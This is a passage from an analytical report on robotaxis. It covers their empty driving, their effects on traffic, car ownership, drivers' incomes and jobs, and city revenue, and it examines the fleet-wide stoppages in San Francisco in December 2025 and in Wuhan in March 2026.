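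For each mile with a passenger, Waymo's cars drove 0.71 miles empty and New York's ride-hailing cars drove 0.49. A robotaxi would therefore drive 14.8 per cent more in total to provide the same rides (1.71 miles per passenger-carrying mile, against 1.49). Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent organisation with Open Plans, describes the 14.8 per cent as the gap in deadheading, or empty driving, but that gap is about 45 per cent.

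The figure of 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger is lower than Abdelhalim's figures imply. It means passengers are on board for 58.5 per cent of all miles (1/1.71), which is higher than any plateau Abdelhalim found. The difference may come from later data or from another way of counting empty miles.

| Source of the Waymo figure | Miles with a passenger | Empty miles per passenger-carrying mile | Extra driving compared with New York's 1.49 |
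|---|---|---|---|
| Open Plans | 58.5% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Abdelhalim, since mid-2025 | 55–57% | 0.75–0.82 | 18–22% |
| Abdelhalim, all 29 months | 53.6% | 0.87 | 25% |

Each of these comparisons also compares driving in two different places. New York is dense, so a driver there may find the next passenger sooner than one in California. If 40 per cent of ride-hailing miles are empty, as in the San Francisco region in 2018, human drivers cover 1.67 miles for each mile with a passenger. Waymo's cars recently drove only 5 to 9 per cent more than that. So some of the New York gap is probably a difference between cities, and robotaxis in New York might also find passengers sooner.

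Scarce parking could instead raise the figure. Waymo's cars in California are parked for an estimated 58 per cent of the time they spend waiting for a request. Kerb space is much scarcer in New York, and Open Plans calculates that deadheading rises by 1.5 per cent for each percentage point drop in parked time. If the cars were parked for only 33 per cent of their waiting time, deadheading would rise by 37 per cent, to 0.97 empty miles per passenger-carrying mile, and total driving would be 32 per cent higher than for today's ride-hailing cars. This assumes that a car without a kerb space keeps moving, but a company could also rent garage space.

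These percentages describe robotaxis that replace ride-hailing cars. If 2,000 robotaxis instead joined the existing fleet and no other driver worked less, they would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day, according to Streetsblog NYC, which concedes that the increase would not be massive.

Waymo told Streetsblog NYC that its deadheading is falling and that it has a financial reason to reduce it because it owns its cars. Its deadheading has fallen since 2023, but in Abdelhalim's data the empty share had stopped falling by mid-2025. Waymo also called the idea of replacing the city's whole fleet inaccurate, since it has about 3,500 cars nationwide and New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. That objection is fair for the next few years. Waymo agreed that parking at the kerb is important and offered to help the city plan for it.

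### How passengers would otherwise have travelled

Deadheading may be only part of the driving that robotaxis add to a city. The average Waymo trip in California involved about 6.3 miles of driving, 3.4 with a passenger and 2.9 without. As with ride-hailing, the effect of that trip on total traffic depends on what it replaced:

| What the passenger would have done | Driving avoided | Net change in driving |
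|---|---|---|
| Got a lift from a relative, who then drove home | 6.7 miles | −0.4 miles |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft, with 40% of miles empty | 5.6 miles | +0.7 miles |
| Driven their own car | 3.4 miles | +2.9 miles |
| Taken a bus, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 0 miles | +6.3 miles |

Waymo's 86 million miles added about 9 million miles to California's traffic if every passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft, and all 86 million if they would all have taken the bus or stayed at home. The actual figure is presumably somewhere in between, but mileage reports can't narrow the range. The 9 million estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that drivers who lose a fare go home instead of driving around looking for another.

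Surveys could help show how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled, though ride-hailing surveys gave very different answers to that question. Riggs found that few of the studies in the 2026 review had used the observed behaviour of robotaxi passengers. In Abdelhalim's data, the average trip stayed at about 1.4 people, which gives no sign that strangers had begun to share cars, a change that could limit the extra driving.

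Waymo has entered cities at different times, so researchers could use difference-in-differences, as they did for UberX, to study its effect on bus ridership and traffic, though the effect may be too small to detect while the fleets are small. Waymo's suspension of its Los Angeles service during civil unrest in June 2025 is a poor test, because the unrest itself would have changed people's travel.

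Some new trips would take years to appear. Naz told Lopez that easier travel could encourage people to live further from work. Robotaxis that charge by the mile would encourage this less than private self-driving cars would, because a long daily commute would be expensive.

### Car ownership and parking space

The main argument that robotaxis could reduce traffic in the long run is that people who can always get one might stop owning cars. Owners have already paid for their car, so each extra trip seems cheap, while robotaxi passengers see the full price every time. Former owners might then combine errands or walk more. Fewer cars would also need fewer parking spaces. Millard-Ball cites several modelling studies in which parking demand falls by up to about 90 per cent when all self-driving cars are shared. One of these, by Fagnant and Kockelman, estimated a saving of almost eleven spaces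 per shared car.

In the same study, a fleet about a tenth the size of the one it replaced drove 10 per cent further, because the cars had to drive from one passenger to the next. In a simulation of Seattle, private self-driving cars left downtown to park somewhere cheaper, which saved their owners about $18 a day but increased driving by 2.5 per cent.

The Sacramento experiment offers some evidence on car ownership. Households with a chauffeur drove their other cars 53 per cent less, because one car could take two people to different places. One participant expected to own one car instead of two. But families with children drove their other cars only 19 per cent less. A household that shares one self-driving car may own fewer cars but drive more miles.

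Rush hour limits how many private cars robotaxis can replace. Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, argue that robotaxis are so expensive that companies will want to keep them busy all day. A fleet sized for steady demand cannot serve everyone at 8:30 in the morning, so most commuters who drive would still need their own cars. Truslow and Higgins expect people to keep owning cars for some time. Ride-hailing did not clearly reduce car ownership as hoped, and one estimate found slightly more cars per household after Uber and Lyft arrived.

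Some builders and officials have already planned for less parking. Developers in Cincinnati and Denver designed garages that could become homes or offices, and Chandler, Arizona, lets builders replace up to 40 per cent of required parking with passenger loading zones. Homes and shops on former car parks could make city centres denser and easier to walk around, which would reduce driving. Mattingly expects such redevelopment to take time. Cities would meanwhile lose income from parking and fuel taxes.

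### Safety

Supporters point to a large safety benefit to weigh against the extra driving. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes a study in which Waymo's own researchers found its cars safer than human drivers. Open Plans compared Waymo's cars with New York's professional drivers and found 67 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. Even if robotaxis drove 14.8 per cent further for the same rides, they would have about 62 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's national rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was one and a half times that of New York's for-hire cars. But such crashes are rare, streets differ between cities, and Open Plans says there is too little mileage for a firm conclusion. Waymo had driven about 200 million miles, over which average American drivers would be involved in only two or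 three deaths. IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, notes that no national rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel, which makes crash rates harder to check. The best-supported benefit is therefore fewer minor injuries per mile, and the effect on deaths is still uncertain.

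## What robotaxis do to drivers' incomes and city budgets

*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. Robotaxi companies hope to save most of this money, which is currently drivers' income. Their dispatching software weighs fares against running costs, but it does not count the income drivers lose when passengers switch to robotaxis, or the fuel tax and parking fees that governments stop collecting.

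### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

The Chinese internet company Baidu launched its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan in 2022. By the summer of 2024, nearly 500 of its cars could use 35 per cent of the city's road network, according to the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. Wuhan also had 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars. Baidu planned to add 1,000 robotaxis by the end of the year and was discounting rides heavily. Bloomberg's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) describes a trip of almost 10 kilometres that cost 14 yuan ($1.93) after a discount of almost 26 yuan.

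One local taxi company signed a statement complaining that the technology "makes the lower class hungry" and asked for tighter limits on where robotaxis could go. A part-time ride-hailing driver who took up driving when construction work slowed told Reuters that "everyone will go hungry" (*China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers*). Other drivers told Bloomberg that they were not worried while the fleet was so small.

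Yu and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 daily observations of Wuhan's taxi drivers and a difference-in-differences method to estimate the short-run effect of robotaxis on drivers' incomes. They found that average daily income fell by 10.9 per cent, which they think was probably due to lower demand for taxis. A driver who earns 11,000 yuan a month would lose about 1,200 yuan of it.

They also surveyed the drivers and found that robotaxis had led to longer hours, more stress, lower job satisfaction and more interest in finding other work. If hours rose, income per hour fell by more than 10.9 per cent. A driver who worked 5 per cent longer, for example, would earn about 15 per cent less per hour. But drivers who resent robotaxis may also blame them for problems with other causes, so the survey is weaker evidence than the income records.

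The 10.9 per cent fall in income is surprisingly large for such a small fleet. China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment* cites a projection that Apollo Go would handle 16,800 orders a day in Wuhan by the end of 2024, a share of 4.3 per cent. Even if every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, each of the 18,000 taxis would lose an average of 0.93 fares a day. That would reduce a driver's takings by 10.9 per cent only if the driver normally had eight or nine fares a day. *Shenzhen's shift into robotaxis leaves drivers by the wayside*, by Langley, reports that ride-hailing cars in Shenzhen averaged just over 13 fares a day, in a market that the city itself called saturated.

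Drivers may have lost more than this average in the districts where robotaxis were concentrated. Competition from other human drivers may also have reduced their incomes. China had 6.57 million registered ride-hailing drivers in December 2023, about 29 per cent more than a year earlier. Wuhan's transport authority is among those that have publicly warned that the market is saturated, according to Huxiu's *广州Robotaxi实现单车盈利，网约车司机就业替代与政策应对议题升温* (2026).

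Whether the estimate excludes the effect of competition from ride-hailing depends on the comparison group. Taxi drivers in parts of Wuhan without robotaxis work in the same local economy, but drivers pushed out of the robotaxi districts could move there and compete for fares. That would lower incomes in both groups and make the estimated effect too small. Using drivers in another city would avoid this problem. However, if ride-hailing was growing more slowly there than in Wuhan, the estimated effect of robotaxis would include income that taxi drivers had lost to ride-hailing drivers.

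Baidu's discounts also helped attract passengers, so subsidies may explain part of the loss. A company that charged the full 40 yuan for the trip Bloomberg took would presumably have drawn fewer people away from taxis. But robotaxis may no longer need such large subsidies. Huxiu reports that by October 2026 a robotaxi fleet in Guangzhou was covering its costs, and that Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 rides a day.

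Robotaxis therefore probably reduced taxi drivers' incomes in Wuhan, but the 10.9 per cent figure is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere. *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) found that Apollo Go had expanded faster in Wuhan than Waymo had in San Francisco, and attributed the difference largely to government direction and support rather than to technology.

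### When robotaxis bring customers to human drivers

Ride-hailing drivers may sometimes gain from robotaxis. *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, studied a large ride-hailing platform in Asia that offered both robotaxis and cars with human drivers. When a customer was willing to take either, the platform sent whichever was available, so chance largely determined who got a robotaxi. Customers who had ridden in one took 23.2 per cent more rides a week on the platform than they otherwise would have. Their ordinary rides, booked without the robotaxi option, also rose by 10.2 per cent.

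Some of these customers had switched from rival platforms, whose drivers presumably lost their business. But people who used only this platform also took more rides in the areas with robotaxis, which suggests that some of the demand was new. Because the study tracked customers, it does not show that any driver's income rose. Its findings are compatible with the Wuhan result, because a platform's own drivers can gain customers while conventional taxis lose them.

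### What American drivers earn

The main American evidence comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings and sells the data. Quartz describes the company's first findings, which cover five metropolitan areas with robotaxis in the last quarter of 2025. Drivers there completed fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, and the drop was twice as large as the national one. Hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, although gross pay per trip rose in most of the cities.

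A later report, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, is more encouraging for drivers. It covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. Platforms kept a smaller share of the fare in all five cities by the end of that period, and drivers' quarterly earnings in San Francisco rose 16 per cent.

| Measure | Period | Cities with robotaxis | National comparison |
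|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Share of online time with a passenger | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | −2.5% | −2.1% |
| Share of the fare kept by the platform | Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | −17.6% | +6.9% |
| Bonus pay per trip | Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | +186% | +41% |

The two reports can both be right, because they cover different periods and measure different things. Base pay leaves out bonuses and incentives, which together rose from $0.91 to $1.61 per trip in the robotaxi cities. Suppose a driver makes two trips an hour at $12 base pay each. That is $24 an hour, or $25.82 with the earlier bonuses and incentives. If trips per hour then fall by 5 per cent, base pay drops to $22.80 an hour, but the higher bonuses and incentives keep the total almost unchanged at $25.86.

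Quarterly earnings also depend on how long people work. In San Francisco, the median passenger still paid $16.95 a trip, while the platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers received the whole difference, their pay per trip rose from about $13.85 to $15.31, or 10.5 per cent. To earn 16 per cent more in a quarter, they would also have needed to make about 5 per cent more trips. If they were still completing fewer trips per hour, they must have worked longer hours. This is only a rough reconstruction, because medians do not add up exactly. Average earnings could also have risen because some occasional drivers stopped driving, leaving a larger share of full-time drivers in the data.

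Gridwise says it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on these markets. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees in San Francisco to keep drivers who were losing passengers to Waymo, but competition between the two companies or a change in their insurance costs could have had the same result. Robotaxi companies also choose cities for their size, weather and rules, so those cities may already have been changing differently from the rest of the country. With only five cities, one unusual city can greatly affect the average. A stronger study would compare drivers just inside and just outside a robotaxi service area, before and after it expands, and account for drivers who cross the boundary.

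Quartz points out that ride-hailing drivers have no medallion to lose, but many have car loans and insurance to pay. It also argues that money leaves the local economy when a robotaxi replaces a driver. On the San Francisco figures, about $15 of a $17 fare goes to a driver, who spends much of it nearby. Waymo's fares go to Alphabet, which pays for local cleaning, charging and repairs. The argument is plausible, but the net loss is less than $15 because a driver also spends part of the money on fuel and a car made elsewhere.

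### How many jobs would remain

George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024), by Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Helveston, estimates that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent. The estimate comes from a model of the staff that a robotaxi service needs, based on company and regulatory documents, observations of commercial services, and interviews with 27 experts on operations and regulation.

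The remaining work includes helping cars remotely when they get stuck, going out to recover them, cleaning, maintenance and customer support. The model predicts that these jobs would pay more than taxi driving. In the model, labour is still a significant cost, and a robotaxi's ability to compete depends most on how far it drives in a year and how much of its time it spends carrying passengers.

The range depends heavily on how many cars each worker can look after. If one remote assistant can handle 20 cars instead of 10, the company needs half as many assistants. It may still need more staff than an average day requires, because faults can affect many cars at once. For example, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

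The estimate covers only the replacement of taxis, but cheaper rides could lead people to travel more. If staff numbers grew in proportion to rides, robotaxis would have to provide 2.3 to 4.2 times as many rides as the taxis they replaced to employ as many people. Even then, the new jobs would not necessarily go to former drivers, who may lack the skills or live too far away. According to The Irish Times, half of the 72 workers at a Lyft depot in Nashville that services Waymo cars are former drivers. By comparison, London, where driverless taxis arrived in 2026, has nearly 15,000 black cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers.

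Robotaxis can't have eliminated many driving jobs so far, because only about 8,000 were in commercial service worldwide at the end of 2025. S&P Global projects that self-driving cars will provide roughly 10 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, according to Quartz.

### Driving as a first job or a last resort

A count of displaced drivers leaves out people who would have become drivers later. Many of them are immigrants, because taxi work requires few formal qualifications and lets people fit their hours around a language course. *The labor market impact of a taxi driver's license* (Karadja and Sundberg, 2023) measures what access to this work is worth in Sweden, where about half of taxi drivers are foreign-born.

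The study linked the results of every written taxi exam between 2004 and 2017, covering about 55,000 people, to official records of jobs, income and benefits. It compared people who had passed with people who had not yet passed. About 60 per cent of those who passed worked for a taxi firm within a year.

Immigrants' monthly earnings rose by nearly 50 per cent, or at least 5,000 kronor, between one and three years after they passed. People born in Sweden gained about 2,000 kronor, or roughly 10 per cent. After three years, immigrants were 12.5 percentage points less likely to receive means-tested benefits, a fall of nearly a quarter. Earnings rose twice as much for immigrants who had been in Sweden for three to five years as for those who had been there longer.

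Comparing people who all eventually pass the exams is better than comparing taxi drivers with the general population, but it may still overstate the gain from taxi work. Immigrants' incomes had fallen in the year before they passed, perhaps because they had lost a job or were studying for the exams, and some of those incomes would have recovered without taxi work. Karadja and Sundberg got similar results with a newer statistical method, but no method can fully separate this recovery from the effect of taxi work.

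Simply reversing the results also wouldn't show how much income a driver would lose to robotaxis. Somebody who has driven a taxi for ten years may speak better Swedish than on arrival and have other options. The larger loss may fall on an immigrant who arrives in 2035, finds no taxi job and stays on benefits longer. A survey of drivers who had lost work to robotaxis would miss that person, and the public cost would appear in the welfare budget, where nobody is likely to connect it with transport. Economists usually expect displaced workers to find new jobs, but Karadja told The Irish Times that this was "the optimistic take", since immigrants in many European countries already struggle to find work.

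In China, people often turn to driving after losing another job. In a survey of more than 5,400 ride-hailing drivers in 13 provinces, reported by Huxiu, 77 per cent had started after becoming unemployed and 62.8 per cent were the only person in their family with a job. Their average age was 39.8, and Huxiu writes that workers over 35 have trouble finding suitable jobs elsewhere. Driving pays fairly well for people in that position. Yicai Global's *Ride-Hailing Car Drivers Are China's Second-Highest Paid Blue-Collar Workers, Survey Shows* gives an average of 7,623 yuan a month, and more than 81 per cent of drivers said they were satisfied.

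China Policy reports that He Bin, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that ride-hailing drivers can find other jobs and that they also took business from taxis. He thinks slowing the rollout of robotaxis to protect them would put short-term interests ahead of long-term ones. The comparison with taxis is fair, but ride-hailing replaced one driving job with another that was easier to get. Robotaxis would remove the work these drivers chose when their previous jobs disappeared.

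### Fuel tax, parking fees and charges by the mile

Governments pay for roads partly through taxes on petrol, which Waymo's electric cars don't use. *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, by Abdelhalim for the Eno Center for Transportation, estimates the missing revenue. Waymo's cars drove 66.7 million miles in commercial service in California in 2025. Covering that distance in petrol SUVs that get 22 miles per gallon would have raised over $2.7 million in fuel taxes. The robotaxis also spent 3.5 million hours waiting between passengers, and parking them for that time at downtown prices would have cost between $17 million and $27 million.

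These figures don't measure how much California lost because of Waymo. Many ride-hailing drivers use cars that are more efficient than an SUV. The fuel tax would have been about $1.2 million at 50 miles per gallon, and zero for electric cars. The parking estimate is even less certain. Human drivers also wait for requests without paying for parking, so replacing them with robotaxis costs the city little in fees. The total also depends on the price of parking, and would be about $10 million at $2.94 an hour, the average Millard-Ball used for paid parking in downtown San Francisco.

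Cities may lose parking revenue when people take robotaxis instead of driving. If someone who used to pay $15 a day to park in a city garage starts commuting by robotaxi, the city loses $15 for each day they would have parked.

The effects on fines and airport charges are harder to estimate. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit won't get speeding fines, but it can still stop illegally and get a parking ticket. An airport that charges for each pickup can collect the same fee from a robotaxi as from an Uber, so its income should fall only if robotaxis get a lower rate or passengers stop paying to park at the terminal.

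A committee of the US House of Representatives has proposed an annual registration fee for electric cars. Abdelhalim objects that a flat fee would charge a family car and a robotaxi the same amount, although the average Waymo car in California drives about four times as far as the average Californian. At a hypothetical $200 a year, a household that drives 11,700 miles would pay 1.7 cents a mile, while Waymo, at 46,675 miles per car, would pay 0.4 cents. He proposes charging commercial self-driving fleets by the mile instead, which would be fairly simple because the companies already record and report their mileage. California and Oregon have piloted per-mile charges.

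A charge of about 4 cents a mile would replace the $2.7 million. But it would add only about 12 cents for the 2.9 miles that a Waymo car drives empty on an average trip, so it would do little to discourage empty driving. To reduce traffic, a city would have to charge much more, at least on busy streets or for empty cars. The Irish Times reports that some American cities are also considering a tax on robotaxi operators to help drivers retrain.

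### Cheaper rides and people who cannot drive

Robotaxis do not yet generally save passengers money. The International Energy Agency, cited by Salvador, found that the rides still cost more than ride-hailing in both the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed. Langley found that robotaxis in one district of Shenzhen charged more than the cheapest ride-hailing service but less than traditional taxis.

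According to Quartz, robotaxis are projected to become more than 60 per cent cheaper than rides with human drivers, which have a median cost of $3.25 a mile. Waymo's average passenger trip in California is 3.4 miles. A 60 per cent reduction would cut the fare for that distance from about $11 to $4.40, saving someone who takes two such trips a week about $690 a year.

Much of this saving would come from drivers' incomes. If a fare falls by $5 because the company no longer pays a driver $5, the passenger gains what the driver loses. Society gains overall if the driver then does other useful work, and if lower fares let people make trips they could not afford before. Both gains are possible. Riders in the Cairo experiment travelled much more when Uber trips were half price.

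People who cannot drive have the strongest claim to such trips. The columnist in The Irish Times looks forward to visiting friends by robotaxi when too frail to drive. The Sacramento chauffeur experiment suggested that retired and disabled people could gain a lot. But most people who can order a robotaxi can already order an Uber, so a city with good ride-hailing gains only if the robotaxi is cheaper, more reliable or more comfortable. Some passengers prefer to travel without a driver. Shine's *Driverless taxis augur a new road ahead* reports that supporters in China like the cleaner cars and not having to make conversation.

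In Sweden, public contracts for services such as medical and school transport provide about half of taxi firms' income, according to Karadja and Sundberg. A city could save money by giving these contracts to robotaxi companies. But a patient who needs help walking from the front door to the car would still need somebody to come along, and if the city paid for that person, it would lose much of the saving.

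## When a whole robotaxi fleet stops at once

Robotaxi companies save money by removing the driver, but this also removes the person who would steer a stuck car out of the way. Human drivers get lost or fall ill, and their cars break down, but mostly one at a time and for unrelated reasons. The cars in a robotaxi fleet depend on the same software, remote staff and data network, so one fault or unusual event can stop many of them together, which engineers call a *correlated failure*.

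In November 2026, Waymo recalled about 4,500 robotaxis after eleven had driven into closed freeway lanes since the start of October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The others ran the same software and could have made the same mistake. An advantage of shared software is that a single update can correct every car.

Companies often program robotaxis to stop and request help when the software can't determine what to do. This works for one car because waiting is usually safer than guessing, and other drivers can go round it. But if a hundred cars stop in the same hour, they also block the streets that people would use to get past. After the San Francisco power cut described below, Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Remote staff may then have to move certain cars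 before others, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

### Why an average failure rate hides the risk

Suppose a company's robotaxis get stuck 100 times in a month, and one of its five crews has to spend 20 minutes clearing each car. Twenty minutes is about the average time needed to resolve a Waymo stoppage, according to Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor cited by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo. If the stops are scattered over the month, there are about three a day and a crew is nearly always free. If all 100 cars stop at once, the crews clear five every 20 minutes, and the last car blocks the road for nearly seven hours.

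| | Scattered over a month | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in the month | 100 | 100 |
| Average time a car blocks the road | 20 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Longest time a car blocks the road | about 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Total for all cars | 33 hours | 350 hours |

In the second case, the cars block roads for more than ten times as long and an ambulance is much more likely to meet one, but a regulator who looked only at the number of stops per month would see no difference. If an ambulance's route crosses 20 of a city's 1,000 main junctions, a single car stopped at a random junction has a 2 per cent chance of being on the route. With 100 cars stopped at random junctions, the chance that at least one is on the route is about 87 per cent.

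A record of isolated stops is also a poor guide to the risk of a mass stoppage. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck 0.1 per cent of the time, so on average one is stuck at any moment. If the cars fail independently, ten or more will be stuck at once only about one ten-millionth of the time. If they always fail together, the average is still one, but all 1,000 are stuck for about 43 minutes a month.

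### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts. The delays therefore came more from a procedure that Waymo had not adapted to a larger fleet than from the machine learning, which mostly recognised the dark signals.

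Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose all 70 were on duty and each could answer one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars would wait little. At 100, the queue would grow by 30 every minute, and a car that joined it after ten minutes would have 300 ahead of it and wait more than four minutes. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie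 Mellon University, told Mexico Business News in *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. A company saves money by employing only enough remote staff for ordinary days, much as Louisville's schools saved buses by cutting the spare minutes between trips.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency and the city's fire, police and emergency departments identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because refusing new passengers did not clear the cars already on the street. In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes.

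Robotaxis also hindered three emergency responses. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo before more crews could get in. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire, and a third stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

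Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer by 829 cars. KQED and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, exaggerate the number of cars when they write that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In about 60, staff or tow trucks had to retrieve it. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so the cars' requests for help caused fewer than 1,593.

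Nobody has a good estimate of how much the robotaxis added to the gridlock. With so many signals dark, traffic would have been bad anyway, and SFMTA concedes that the two effects are hard to separate. Researchers would need to know where each car stopped and for how long, but Waymo treats those details as confidential and at first withheld even the total number of stops. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections.

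Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. It also did not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, although the fire and emergency departments had asked it to.

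The stoppage also strengthened the case of people who already opposed robotaxis for other reasons. One Uber and Lyft driver told Axios that California should limit self-driving cars to 5 per cent of the state's ride-hailing fleet (*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

### The Wuhan failure, March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage apparently began inside the company, unlike the one in San Francisco, which had an outside cause. Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March 2026 that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police published their statement early the next morning, which may be why some accounts date the failure to April.

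About 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, while the Chinese news site Ifeng (July 2026) reports 80 to 100. Estimates of the whole Wuhan fleet differ much more, from about 400 cars (Sing Tao Headline, 2026) to more than 1,000 (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). The failure therefore stopped roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet.

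The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause. Ifeng reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) also thought a broken communication link was the likely cause. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but Baidu had not confirmed it or published a cause by early September.

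Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor way to reduce risk on a fast road at night. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, a passenger named Lu said his car stopped in the middle of an elevated road while lorries sped past on both sides. The emergency button brought no help. After nearly two hours the car moved to the side of the road by itself, but he did not dare get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 p.m. The doors did open, so it was mainly the traffic that kept passengers inside. Some vehicles rear-ended the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

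Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Residents saw its cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, Ifeng (August 2026) reported that passengers could again order rides in three districts, about four months after the failure. Service was still patchy a month later. FintecDaily (2026) reported that the reopened areas were mostly suburban and that customers in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

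The suspension may also help test an earlier study's estimate that robotaxis reduced Wuhan taxi drivers' incomes. If they did, those incomes should have risen after 1 April compared with taxi drivers' incomes in a similar city.

### Inspections and a pause in new permits

The failure soon affected companies whose cars had kept running. On 14 April, three national ministries told local authorities across China to inspect their self-driving programmes and correct any problems, and asked for better emergency plans, according to *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026).

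Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits. The Straits Times' version of the article, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, explains that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were operating normally. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, so the pause is less well documented than the inspections.

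The inspections ended in late June and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. If these reports are right, a failure lasting a few hours at one company held back the industry's growth for about three months. A company is unlikely to consider this second-order effect when it decides how much to spend on a backup connection.

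Ifeng reports that officials also finished drafting a national safety standard in June. The standard would require a car to respond sensibly using its own computer when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. This requirement addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan and would also have been relevant in San Francisco, where the cars waited for people who could not answer in time.

### Earlier warnings from San Francisco

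San Francisco officials had warned about stalled robotaxis more than two years before the power cut. In August 2023, shortly before the state approved Waymo's full commercial service, the city told the state regulator that its fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). Cars had stopped in front of emergency vehicles, blocked fire stations and driven into emergency scenes.

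Most people could see from these reports that a stalled car might delay an ambulance, but the 50 separate incidents did not show that a power cut would overwhelm the remote staff. A more specific warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency. They spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

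The December events, which Waymo called a "novel challenge", were a new combination, but power cuts were not new and Waymo already knew that its cars sometimes requested help at unlit traffic lights. The stoppage was partly due to what Merton called error, because Waymo assumed that a procedure that had worked in smaller power cuts would keep working. Baidu had even more warning, since the San Francisco stoppage had made international news three months earlier.

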